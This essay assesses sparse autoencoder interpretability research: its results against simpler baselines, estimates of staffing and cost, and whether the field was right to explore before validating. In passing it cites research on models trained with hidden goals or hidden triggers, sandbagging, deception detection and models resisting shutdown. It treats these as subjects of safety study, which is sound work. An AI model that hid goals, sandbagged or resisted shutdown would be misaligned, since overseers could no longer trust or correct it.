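Measuring accuracy and frequency separately shows whether a difference is common or merely reliable. In one test, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice also gave harmful advice in other conversations. The hypothesis describing this behavior had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%, so it applied to about 17 of the 500 pairs.

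Across three comparisons, the SAE method and the language model were about equally accurate, and their hypotheses were similar in how often they applied and how interesting they were. The methods differed mainly in how they described what they found. A preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the stable version. The language model described this difference as more tables, while the SAE method described it as more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters used to draw them. Only the language model detected that the model trained on financial advice gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The SAE method was better at details such as mathematical notation.

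Neither method found the planted difference in a third model, which had been fine-tuned to assume that its user was a woman. The assumption never appeared in the model's answers to these prompts, so no method that analyzes only the answers could have found it. Kempf and colleagues thought that access to the model's internals might have revealed it. Their results are therefore evidence against using SAEs to analyze text, but not against using an SAE trained on the activations of the model under study.

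### Classifying personal information

Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built classifiers for personal information, a rare case in which SAEs succeeded with a concept known in advance. DeepMind's team called the result an "interesting counterpoint" to its own, because classifiers that used SAE latents seemed to do better than the alternatives. However, they did worse than the alternatives on English-only data.

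This suggests that the advantage came from generalising across languages. Anthropic's classifiers for prompts about biological weapons had shown the same advantage, but the latents that Kantamneni and colleagues tested had not, so latents do not always provide it. A company with users in many languages and labelled examples in only a few has reason to test latents, while one that works only in English can probably use an ordinary probe.

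### How well the rule holds

Researchers knew the concept in advance in some of these uses but not in others. The table includes the earlier example of a company that wanted to keep regular expressions out of its tests.

| Task | Concept known? | What SAEs or transcoders added | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one model's hidden goal | No | Helped some teams and agents | Searching the training data |
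| Auditing 56 models | No | Little | Prompts written by another model |
| Explaining a rhyme | No | Evidence of a plan | A probe, if someone suspects the plan |
| Explaining emergent misalignment | No | A possible cause | Reading answers, which reveals the harm but not the cause |
| Predicting clicks on headlines | No | Better hypotheses than the baselines | Prompting a language model |
| Comparing two models' answers | No | Details of wording and format | A language model, about equally good |
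| Steering against test recognition | Yes | No gain | A vector from two prompts |
| Classifying personal information | Yes | Better results overall | Other classifiers, better in English |
| Avoiding regular expressions | Yes | Better control than trained detectors | Checking each line for a match |

For known concepts, the rule is useful advice about what to try first, but it has exceptions. *Position* itself allows for them and cites work on removing concepts from image generators, where SAEs performed well compared with other methods. Arad and colleagues also got much better steering results once they selected latents based on how each one affected the output.

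Latents are often unreliable for control because knowing when a latent fires doesn't tell a researcher what changing it will do. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this for three SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B. They removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed each time:

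effect = scores with x̂ minus the latent's part − scores with x̂

Few latents had effects that pointed in roughly the same direction every time, as those of a simple control would. Latents linked to stable facts, such as which country a city is in, tended to have effects along several related directions. Latents that helped the model copy a word or apply a rule from the prompt mostly had scattered effects, because the word to copy was different each time.

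This is a strict test of whether a latent is useful for steering. A latent that makes a model write in French would raise the scores of different words in different sentences but still be useful to anyone who wanted French. Still, the result helps explain why a clear description of a latent is a poor guide to what steering with it will do. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that work with SAEs, shows a similar gap. The best agents scored 92.91 for finding latents that fire selectively and 31.47 for steering, compared with a human expert's 98.92 and 57.75.

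The rule is less helpful for unknown concepts because it doesn't distinguish discoveries about text from discoveries about what happens inside a model. When the evidence is in the model's answers or training data, a language model or search tool can usually look for it too, and both have improved quickly. SAEs are most useful relative to these tools when the text doesn't settle the question, as with the planned rhyme. Even then, a researcher needs a reason to look at that moment and a way to test the explanation without relying on the latent's label.

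Some tasks fit neither half of the rule. SHIFT, for example, is meant for cases where researchers can name a concept, such as gender, but don't have the labelled examples to train a probe for it.

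## How much effort went in, what it displaced and what it left behind

There is no audited total of the people or money that went into SAE research. Companies don't report spending by method, and many SAE researchers also worked on other things. The estimate below is based on rough headcounts, with each assumption stated so that readers can change the ones they doubt.

### How many people

The best estimates of staffing come from an annual survey of the field. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimates that SAE research occupied the equivalent of 10 to 50 people working full time. The next edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), gives 50 to 100 for "sparse coding" in the year ending November 2025.

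These figures are guesses by people who say they are not specialists in most of what they cover. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025, and used only public information. The entries also overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. In the 2025 edition, Anthropic's work on auditing agents appears under Sam Marks's name and again under Trenton Bricken's. The entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have the same range, 30 to 60 FTEs, and the same ten names. One of the ten is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who presumably spent little of his time on this work.

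Taken literally, the two editions show SAE work growing sharply in the year that Google DeepMind gave it a lower priority. Part of that growth is probably not real, because the 2025 entry is broad and includes papers on crosscoders, transcoders and models that process images. Arb Research thinks the whole field grows around 20% a year. If SAE work had grown at that rate, the 2025 range would imply 42 to 83 FTEs in 2024, which hardly overlaps with the published 10 to 50.

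Team sizes also suggest that the bottom of the 2024 range is too low. Anthropic's interpretability group had 17 people in April 2024. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists eight authors for the Google DeepMind team's December 2025 statement of its new direction. That is a rough guide to the team's size in 2024, though it may have changed size by then. If these 25 people had spent half their time on SAEs in 2024, that would be 12.5 FTEs, not counting OpenAI, Apollo Research, universities, independent researchers and fellows.

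Fellowships add less to the total effort than their visibility suggests. Twenty fellows working full time for six months supply ten FTE-years. Fellows' SAEs and code strongly influenced what other people worked on, but most of the paid time was probably outside fellowships.

### How many papers

Searching for the phrase "sparse autoencoder" is a poor way to count papers. It returns older work on other problems, including the 2013 research from which OpenAI took TopK, and it misses many relevant studies. Only 21 of the 44 works that Arb Research lists under sparse coding mention SAEs in their titles. The other 23 include Ferrando and Obeso's study of known and unknown names.

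The reviewers' own lists are more useful because people checked them. The 2024 edition has 17 items under SAEs, one of which is the company Goodfire, and two of which are OpenAI's paper and its announcement of the same work. The 2025 edition has 44. But the whole review also grew, from about 300 links to about 800, partly because the reviewers "looked harder". As a share of all links, SAE work was

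17 / 300 ≈ 5.7% in 2024

44 / 800 ≈ 5.5% in 2025

The lists give no sign that SAEs took up a growing share of safety research in 2025, or that interest collapsed after DeepMind's announcement in March. They can't rule out a later decline, because the 2025 edition includes four months before the announcement and papers often appear many months after the work behind them.

SAEs dominated discussion of interpretability, but their share is only 5% or 6% because the review covers all technical safety research. That includes training models to follow instructions, which the 2024 edition estimates at more than 1,000 FTEs. The share within interpretability was much larger. The same edition estimates "100+" FTEs for interpretability in general, in a catch-all entry that overlaps with the one for SAEs.

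### From people to money

The calculation covers the period from Conjecture's first report in late 2022 to DeepMind's announcement in March 2025.

| Period | Low (FTE-years) | High (FTE-years) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to November 2023 | 5 | 15 | Assumption: a few small groups |
| December 2023 to November 2024 | 10 | 50 | The 2024 review |
| December 2024 to March 2025 | 17 | 33 | A third of the 2025 review's figures |
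| Total | 32 | 98 | |

The next step is the cost of one FTE-year. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gives headcounts and publicly announced funding for three non-profit groups with technical staff. If its label "2023-4" means two full years, the funding works out as follows:

| Group | FTEs | Announced funding | Funding per FTE per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 9 | $6.40 million | $355,000 |
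| FAR AI | 25 | $10.26 million | $205,000 |
| EleutherAI, interpretability team | 6 | $2.64 million | $220,000 |

Announced funding may differ from actual spending, because a grant may pay for later years and a group may have unannounced funding. The headcounts are also estimates. Still, the three results are close enough to support a range of $200,000 to $350,000 for non-profits and universities, including offices and ordinary computing, though doctoral students would cost less.

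Company researchers cost more, and there is no comparable public figure for them. The calculation assumes $500,000 to $1 million a year, including shares and overheads, and that companies employed half of the FTEs. The average is then $350,000 to $675,000, which gives

low: 32 × $350,000 ≈ $11 million

high: 98 × $675,000 ≈ $66 million

Replacing the 2024 review's figure of 10 to 50 FTEs with the 42 to 83 implied by steady growth raises the total to between 63 and 132 FTE-years, and the cost to between $22 million and $89 million. The most plausible cost is a few tens of millions of dollars. The estimate depends most on the headcount, then on the assumption about company pay.

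Very little of this effort can be traced to particular grants or investments. The 2024 review lists SAE funding as "Millions?". It lists $4 billion for Anthropic but notes that the share spent on safety is unknown, so none of that sum can be assigned to SAEs. EleutherAI's funding is slightly easier to trace. One of the three works listed for its interpretability team is about explaining SAE latents automatically, and a third of the team's funding is about $0.9 million. That figure is only an illustration, since the three projects may not have cost the same.

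Large training runs add to the total, but probably less than salaries do. Gemma Scope used about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, or roughly 6.5 × 10²² operations. Suppose a rented processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $3 an hour. The project would then have needed

6.5 × 10²² / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 45,000 hours

at a cost of about $135,000. If the processors had worked at only a tenth of that speed, the bill would have been about $1.4 million. Storage is extra. Anthropic's and OpenAI's largest dictionaries may have cost more, and neither company has said how much. But unless their runs were far more expensive than Gemma Scope's, the scarce resource was researchers' time.

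### What the same people might have done

Money spent on SAEs was a loss only to the extent that something better was available. The obvious candidates are probes, steering and model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known fault, such as a hidden goal, so they can study it. The table below gives the reviews' estimates for related work. The categories changed between editions, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

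| Work | 2024 (FTEs) | 2025 (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs or sparse coding | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Steering | "10+?" | 20–100 |
| Detecting lies and deception | 1–10 | 10–50 |
| Monitoring concepts, often with probes | 10–100 (all concept-based interpretability) | 50–100 |
| Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning | No separate entry | 10–30 |
| Attacking models and inducing bad behaviour in them | 10–50 | 100+ |

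Deception detection looks like the most neglected of the areas compared. In 2024, perhaps a fifth as many people worked on it as on SAEs, though detecting deception was one of the main reasons people gave for working on SAEs. The 2024 review also describes a group of three, including Kieron Kretschmar and Walter Laurito, who were developing ways to detect dishonesty from a model's internals. They were volunteers or paid for the work themselves, and had no announced funding, while SAE research had money from "everyone, roughly". By the 2025 edition, the funders of lie detection included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute.

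The fact that one group went unfunded doesn't show that funders turned it down to pay for SAEs. Probes take so little labour that a small headcount is weaker evidence of neglect for them than it would be for SAEs. A shortage of people also didn't stop researchers from publishing influential work with simple methods during the SAE boom. The 2024 review lists *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, on detecting models with hidden triggers, and *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*.

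The best count of research on model organisms covers company papers. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) categorized 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nineteen (24%) were on mechanistic interpretability and one was on model organisms.

This striking imbalance is weak evidence against SAEs in particular. The 19 papers cover all of mechanistic interpretability, and 21 of the 31 months came before "Towards Monosemanticity". Each paper could count in only one category. Delaney and colleagues also point out that interpretability research is relatively easy to publish, whereas companies may keep some other safety work private, so a count of papers probably overstates interpretability's share of the effort. They did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to study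 model organisms, which could explain why there was only one paper on that topic, for reasons unrelated to SAEs.

They forecast that such work might progress slowly without outside support, but it grew quickly, so any delay SAEs caused was short. The 2025 review lists 17 works on emergent misalignment alone, which it calls a new agenda, and several of them involve deliberately training faulty models.

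There is better evidence of displacement within Google DeepMind's interpretability team, whose researchers turned to other problems after they stopped giving SAEs priority. According to Arb Research's lists for 2025, Neel Nanda worked with Clément Dumas and Julian Minder on what changes when a base model becomes a chat model; Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Nanda wrote about the difficulty of evaluating deception detectors; and Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated why models resist being shut down. These are some of the people who had built or studied Gemma Scope, and they might have done this kind of work earlier if they had not spent the time on SAEs.

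The team could not have done all of its 2025 programme in 2024. OpenAI's first model that reasons at length before answering came out in September 2024, and nobody had yet reported emergent misalignment. The team could have compared base and chat models, or tested probes on deception, at any time that year. A fair estimate of the displaced work would therefore include many more probing and steering studies and some early work on model organisms, but not all of the 2025 programme.

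Of the displaced work, comparing SAEs with baselines would have taken the least effort. Kantamneni and colleagues' study of 113 datasets had five authors. If each of them spent half a year on it, the study took 2.5 FTE-years, or between 3% and 8% of the 32 to 98 FTE-years estimated above. A smaller study on a single model would have taken less. Researchers could therefore have compared SAEs with probes while still developing SAEs.

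### Researchers and their skills

Several people who helped to establish SAEs now apply their experience to other methods. Hoagy Cunningham, who led one of the two main 2023 papers, later led work at Anthropic on making safety classifiers need less compute by reusing a model's representations. Joseph Bloom moved to the UK AI Security Institute, where he has worked on detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Adam Karvonen, a co-author of SAEBench, worked with Marks on making language models' decisions fairer by intervening on their internals. Bricken, Cunningham and Adam Jermyn co-authored Anthropic's study of a model with a hidden goal.

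SAEs deserve only part of the credit for this. Without them, the fellowships would have trained people on something else, and a project on probes also teaches a newcomer to collect activations, run experiments on a large model and question an attractive result. SAEs added a supply of small, well-defined projects with shared tools. These may have brought in some people who would otherwise have worked outside interpretability, but there is no record of how many.

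### Tools, weights and benchmarks

The trained dictionaries are the clearest example of work that would not exist without the SAE programme. Nobody would have trained hundreds of SAEs for Gemma 2 as a by-product of research on probes. Most of SAELens and the fixes for dead latents, shrinkage and absorption would not exist either. The value of these dictionaries, tools and fixes depends on whether people keep finding uses for dictionaries, such as the exploratory and auditing work described earlier.

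Transcoders and attribution graphs also depended on SAE research. They use the same sparse training, the same displays for reading latents and much of what researchers had learned about what goes wrong. Arb Research lists open circuit-tracing tools that Michael Hanna and others released in 2025, and Prisma, a toolkit that extends this kind of analysis to images and video. Someone might have invented transcoders without SAEs, since replacing part of a network with a simpler one is an old idea, but they would have had to solve the same training problems first.

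Other tools depended less on SAEs. OpenAI had already used language models to explain neurons before the SAE boom, so automatic explanation would have developed anyway. SAEs gave researchers a reason to make it work for millions of units. Neuronpedia likewise began with neurons and now hosts tools that have little to do with SAEs.

The benchmarks differ in how useful they are outside SAE research. SAEBench has little purpose without SAEs, and Chanin audited it and found two of its tests unfit even for comparing them. Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets can test any kind of probe. *AxBench* took its concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents but could have used another list. Aaron Mueller and others released MIB, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability in general, which Arb Research lists under reverse engineering rather than sparse coding. Researchers would probably have built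 something like these last three eventually, but the argument over SAEs gave them a reason to do it in 2025.

### Testing against baselines

The same argument changed what SAE researchers publish. Of the 17 items listed in the 2024 review, only one or two are mainly about testing or criticising SAEs, most clearly the paper on feature absorption. In the 2025 list, about nine of the 44 items have titles indicating a test or criticism, including *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* Titles are a crude measure. Most methods also attract more criticism as they age, so some of this increase would have happened even if SAEs had not disappointed researchers.

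Comparing a new method with a simple one is ordinary practice in the rest of machine learning, and interpretability researchers could have learned it without spending tens of millions of dollars. The SAE results did give them an example from their own field, and many of the method's developers were among those who reported the failures. DeepMind's team drew an explicit rule from this example, and by late 2025 the survey had an entry for "pragmatic interpretability", defined by simple tools and feedback from proxy tasks.

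That entry lists only three works, including the DeepMind team's statement of the rule. The team itself also follows the practice unevenly, since it released Gemma Scope 2 without such comparisons.

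## Was it reasonable to explore first and validate later?

Whether researchers were right to turn to SAEs in 2023 and 2024 depends on what they knew at the time and what they could easily have found out. The weak results of 2025 don't by themselves show that they were wrong.

Researchers knew before the Gemma Scope release that the comparison with simpler methods was missing. *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year* (tlevin, 2024), published five days before the release, on 26 July 2024, collected researchers' answers to the question in its title. Neel Nanda replied that SAEs had become "a really big deal" and that many of the top interpretability teams were focused on them. He called them very promising but said nobody had yet shown conclusively that they could beat baselines "in a fair fight on a real world task". These two judgements are compatible, since a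 method can be promising before anyone has proved it.

### What critics said at the time

Some of the criticism is older than the SAE boom. About seven weeks before "Towards Monosemanticity" appeared, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that almost any goal people had for interpretability was probably easier to reach without it. He was unconvinced by Anthropic's early work on dictionary learning. He also doubted that a list of features could show that a model is safe, because a feature isn't dangerous in isolation. A feature that responds to guns, for example, may only mean that the model can recognise a gun.

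His other complaint was that interpretability was too crowded. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects on the ARENA course were about interpretability, and Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. These figures cover all of interpretability and predate the main SAE papers, so SAEs didn't cause the crowding, though they did concentrate effort within an area that was already popular with newcomers.

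Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, wanted interpretability tools to compete on practical tasks. In May 2023, on Filan's AI safety podcast, he described a benchmark he had co-developed (Filan, 2023). It tests whether a tool can find a "Trojan", a fault researchers have deliberately hidden in a network.

A year later, Casper tried to predict Anthropic's next SAE paper. He listed ten things it might achieve and gave each a probability p. When "Scaling Monosemanticity" came out, he reported in *EIS XIII* (2024) that it had achieved three. The other seven included finding and removing a harmful behaviour at least as well as existing methods could. He scored the paper by adding 1 − p for each achievement and subtracting p for each miss, which gave

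3 − (sum of the ten probabilities) = −0.74

His probabilities therefore added up to 3.74, so the paper fell short of his forecast by less than one item. His tone suggested a bigger disappointment, since he also wondered whether "safety washing" explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. Yet he wrote that he did not think SAE research was misguided, and objected instead that Anthropic kept presenting selected examples without comparing its method with others.

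### Tests that were possible in late 2023

By December 2023, researchers could have run at least three kinds of test. They had SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, linear probes needed only labelled text, and steering vectors were familiar enough that Charbel-Raphaël had discussed them in August.

| Test | How to run it | What a poor result would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept | Train a linear probe and a probe on a few latents with the same labelled text, then score both on text of a different kind | These SAEs make worse detectors, at least in a small model |
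| Steering | Add either a latent's direction or a subtraction vector, and compare how strongly the concept appears for the same loss of fluency | These latents are worse controls than a vector that takes minutes to make |
| Finding a planted fault | Train a small model with a hidden trigger, then give some investigators an SAE and others simpler tools | SAEs don't help with discovery, at least for this kind of fault |

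The first test didn't need to be large. Suppose researchers had picked 20 detection tasks and agreed that SAEs would pass if they won at least 15. If the two methods were equally likely to win each task, SAEs would pass only 2% of the time. If SAEs had an 80% chance of winning each task, they would pass 80% of the time.

Agreeing on what a failure meant would have been harder. Replacing Pythia-70M's activations with SAE reconstructions made its predictions noticeably worse, so a supporter could reasonably have blamed the failure on that particular SAE. A model that small is also of little use for studying deception. As Marks argued in 2025, a probe on a few latents may generalise badly even when the SAE is good.

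The planted-fault test would have been the most informative, because SAEs, unlike probes, were supposed to enable discovery. Casper's benchmark provided the basic design, though someone would have had to adapt it to language models. Researchers outside the companies would have had to train SAEs for a capable chat model before they could repeat the test on it or run anything like DeepMind's study of harmful intent.

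SAEs would probably have failed the detection test, since Kantamneni and colleagues later found no average gain even with better SAEs for a much larger model. The likely results of the other two tests are less clear.

### Five people or a hundred

Whether an imperfect test like this is worth running depends on how many people's plans it could change. This example uses invented numbers, with losses and gains both measured in person-years of ordinary research.

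Suppose a new method has a 10% chance of being a good idea, meaning one that would transform the field if people worked on it. A hundred people working on it for two years cost 200. If the idea is good, they produce something worth 3,000. Five people cost 10 and produce a fifth as much, 600. If the idea is bad, nobody produces anything. Without a test, the expected gains are

five people: 0.1 × 600 − 10 = 50

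a hundred people: 0.1 × 3,000 − 200 = 100

Suppose an early test uses 2 units of resources. Bad ideas pass it 10% of the time, and good ideas pass only 60% of the time because their first versions are crude. The overall chance of passing is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15. A pass raises the chance that an idea is good from 10% to 40% (0.06 / 0.15), and a failure lowers it to about 4.7% (0.04 / 0.85).

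| Policy | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Fund five people without a test | 50 |
| Fund five people only if the idea passes | 32.5 |
| Fund a hundred people without a test | 100 |
| Fund a hundred people only if the idea passes | 148 |
| Fund a hundred if it passes and five if it fails | 163.5 |

The test does more harm than good for the small project. Cancelling after a failed test saves 8.5 person-years on average, but the test also rejects four in ten good ideas, an expected loss of 24. For the large project, the expected saving of 170 exceeds the expected loss of 120 by much more than the test itself requires. The best policy is to fund five people regardless of the result and use the test to decide whether to fund the other 95. After a failed test, a 4.7% chance of gaining 600 is still worth more than the 10 person-years that five people would use, but a 4.7% chance of gaining 3,000 is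 worth less than the 200 that a hundred people would use.

Different numbers can reverse the advice for the large project. If both payoffs were twice as big, funding a hundred people without a test would gain 400, and the last row's policy would gain 367.5. If a good idea passed only 30% of the time, the last row's policy would gain about 97, slightly less than the 100 from funding everyone untested. So a person who skips the test needs to believe either that success would be worth a very large amount or that the test would usually miss a good idea. Researchers gave reasons for both beliefs.

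### The case for exploring first

Richard Ngo defended the first belief in a 2023 reply to Charbel-Raphaël. He asked readers to imagine someone listing the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or Galileo having to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. He argued that nobody can see how to do something until someone invents a technique for it. Charbel-Raphaël answered in the comments on *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* that this "proves too much", because it would support any line of research. He thought the only way to judge a research direction was to examine its particular difficulties.

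Charbel-Raphaël seems right about this. Another weakness of Ngo's examples is that they are all successes. To estimate the odds, one would also have to count the curiosity-driven programmes that led nowhere. But Ngo didn't rely on history alone. He thought interpretability was already producing insights into fundamental matters such as superposition. He also agreed, based on counts of student projects, that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

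Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind made a more specific case in the same discussion. He saw interpretability as a bet on new abilities that other safety methods could use. For example, if researchers could check which topics a model was considering internally, two models in a debate could criticise each other's reasoning as well as their stated arguments. He expected it to be very hard to predict which abilities years of work would produce, so he didn't plan backwards from specific ones.

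Shah still wanted more work on downstream tasks. He didn't necessarily expect interpretability to beat the baselines, but thought a task "keeps you honest", because people who don't understand a model will fail at it. Some of his colleagues disagreed, since work chosen to suit a task might avoid basic problems such as superposition. Failing Shah's kind of test wouldn't force researchers to abandon a good idea, because they can lose to a baseline, learn why and carry on.

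The second belief is that an early test would usually miss a good idea, because older methods have an advantage. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 dialogue in which Nanda took part, a sceptical participant introduced the term "industrial policy" for this argument. Governments sometimes subsidise a young industry that can't yet compete with foreign rivals, and funders might likewise support a young research method. The sceptic added the condition that "we do actually care about the final comparison".

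There is direct evidence that early trials of SAEs could mislead. In a later review of his post, Charbel-Raphaël wrote that his friends had tried the general idea and it didn't seem to work. He was surprised when it later did, and suspected that compute had made the difference. His friends were presumably just trying to find interpretable directions, which is easier than beating a probe, and even then the first answer was wrong. Researchers also fixed some faults quickly, including shrinkage, so a verdict from late 2023 would have applied to a design that was soon outdated.

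*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more general objection. It argues that interpretability has overhead that black-box methods avoid, yet researchers judge both by the same results. The projects that survive are then those that met the standard, which may not be those that produced understanding. This is a good reason not to let one benchmark decide which projects continue, but a weaker reason to skip the comparison, since people who want understanding for its own sake can carry on after a poor score.

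### The case against

In the example, funding a hundred people is a single decision, but in practice the hundred chose separately, under similar influences. Agreement among twenty researchers that a method is promising is evidence for it if they reached that view independently, but it adds little to the first opinion if the other nineteen learned about the method from the same few mentors and papers. The two cases look the same from outside, so a newcomer in 2024 could easily have mistaken the popularity of sparse autoencoders for evidence that they worked.

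Similar choices also leave fewer people working on alternatives, which matters most if the popular method fails. Geiger (2024) proposed one alternative in a NeurIPS workshop talk, *The Current State of Interpretability and Ideas for Scaling Up*. He argued that SAE research neglected the tools of causal analysis and that researchers should instead learn from activations recorded after interventions on the model. His approach might have disappointed too, but more work on it in 2024 would have made the field less dependent on one idea.

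The field's usual measure of progress also had no known connection to usefulness. A sceptic in the December 2023 dialogue wanted any research approach to have either a task on which it improves over time or a clear argument that it will eventually be useful. SAE research had no such task, but it did have the argument that superposition was blocking other work and SAEs might remove it. Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's interpretability team, recalled in an informal Anthropic update in July 2024 that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important open problem. A good reply in the dialogue is that hopes of solving superposition need their own justification, because existing results can't provide it if they are a mess.

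Better reconstruction scores couldn't supply it either. In the example, a pass raises the chance that the idea is good because good ideas pass more often than bad ones. If reconstruction would improve just as reliably for a useless method as for a useful one, a year of improvements leaves the chance at 10%. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, similarly argues that interpretability in general mainly lacks criteria for judging whether its findings support decisions outside the field, and that new methods won't fill that gap.

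Short timelines strengthen the case against a large early commitment. Charbel-Raphaël thought that catastrophic risks from AI could arrive in the near future, and many people working on SAEs had similar worries. Suppose there is an even chance that the payoff comes too late to matter. Both payoffs in the example then lose half their value:

five people: 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20

a hundred people: 0.1 × 1,500 − 200 = −50

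Funding a hundred people without a test now loses value, while the small project is still worthwhile. If expansion depends on the test result, the expected gain is 61.5. Researchers who expected powerful AI soon therefore had more reason to test early, even though they had less time to do it.

Publicity had a downside that the example leaves out. Readers of *EIS XIII* discussed letters in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the UK Parliament and President Biden that recent advances had solved the problem of understanding AI models. Two people associated with the letters later admitted that this was false. Casper thought that how Anthropic presented its work had contributed to such misconceptions. Others replied that the firm was responsible, because Anthropic had always said that much remained to be done. Their argument is stronger, but a published comparison with baselines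 would have made the firm's claim harder to defend.

### Whether anyone should have explored

Some people were right to explore first and validate later, and the critics mostly agreed. Charbel-Raphaël wrote that there should probably be some researchers working on interpretability. The sceptic in the December 2023 dialogue called mechanistic interpretability a reasonable bet for some resources and said that the first dictionary-learning results had made them more hopeful. By then, researchers had found latents that were much easier to interpret than neurons, and they had a theory that explained why.

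In the same example, a small project is still worth funding after two failures. If the idea fails the test twice, and the results are independent, the chance that it is good falls to about 2.1%. A 2.1% chance of 600 is worth about 13, which still covers the cost of five people. After a third failure, the project would no longer be worth funding.

### Whether so many should have

Whether this was reasonable depends on who was choosing. A fellow with six months to spend risked little by working on SAEs and learned skills that carried over to other methods. The organiser of the June 2023 ARENA course made a similar point in reply to Charbel-Raphaël's count, saying that the final projects were for practising engineering and teamwork, and that students chose interpretability partly because they had spent so much time around people who did it.

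Mentors, team leaders and funders influenced many careers at once, so they had more reason to ask what the hundredth person working on sparse autoencoders would add. They could also see other work that needed people. The other replies in *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year* mention better model organisms, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and AI control, which tries to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

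A leader who believed that success would be enormously valuable could defend putting a whole team on SAEs, as DeepMind and Anthropic came close to doing. But the evidence at the time didn't justify having several teams, the fellowships and the main public tools all rely on the same belief. No single person decided on that arrangement, so it is hard to assign fault, but anyone with influence over several projects could have kept some of them on other methods.

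### Whether they should have gone on so long without a test

The long delay in validation is the hardest part to defend. Researchers had a fair excuse in late 2023, because SAEs were crude and a failure would have been hard to interpret. That excuse weakened during 2024, as they gained SAEs for GPT-2 Small that needed little compute, then OpenAI's labelled probing tasks and DeepMind's dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. The available tests became more informative while more people's plans came to depend on the results.

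Readers of *EIS XIII* defended the companies, arguing that it was important to know whether SAEs worked on large models. One pointed out that only a company could find that out, while independent researchers could run many of the other experiments. This division of labour is sensible, but it requires independent researchers to have SAEs for models worth testing, and few did before Gemma Scope. By mid-2024 this excuse largely no longer applied, and Nanda was describing the gap himself. DeepMind's team later agreed that it would have progressed faster by testing on tasks.

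An earlier test might have brought the reassessment forward by perhaps six months. At the 2024 staffing rates estimated earlier, six months amounts to between 5 and 25 FTE-years of work, although some of it would have been worth doing anyway.

A single early failure might not have persuaded enthusiasts, who most needed persuading. Someone who had started at 30% instead of 10% would still have put the chance of success at 16% after one failure. The expected return would then be 16% of 3,000, or 480, more than twice the cost of a hundred people. After two independent failures, the chance would be about 8%, and the expected return would barely cover that cost. After three, the chance would be under 4%, and the return would no longer cover it. Persuading enthusiasts would therefore have taken several tests of different kinds. Such tests take time, which was a reason to run the first one early.
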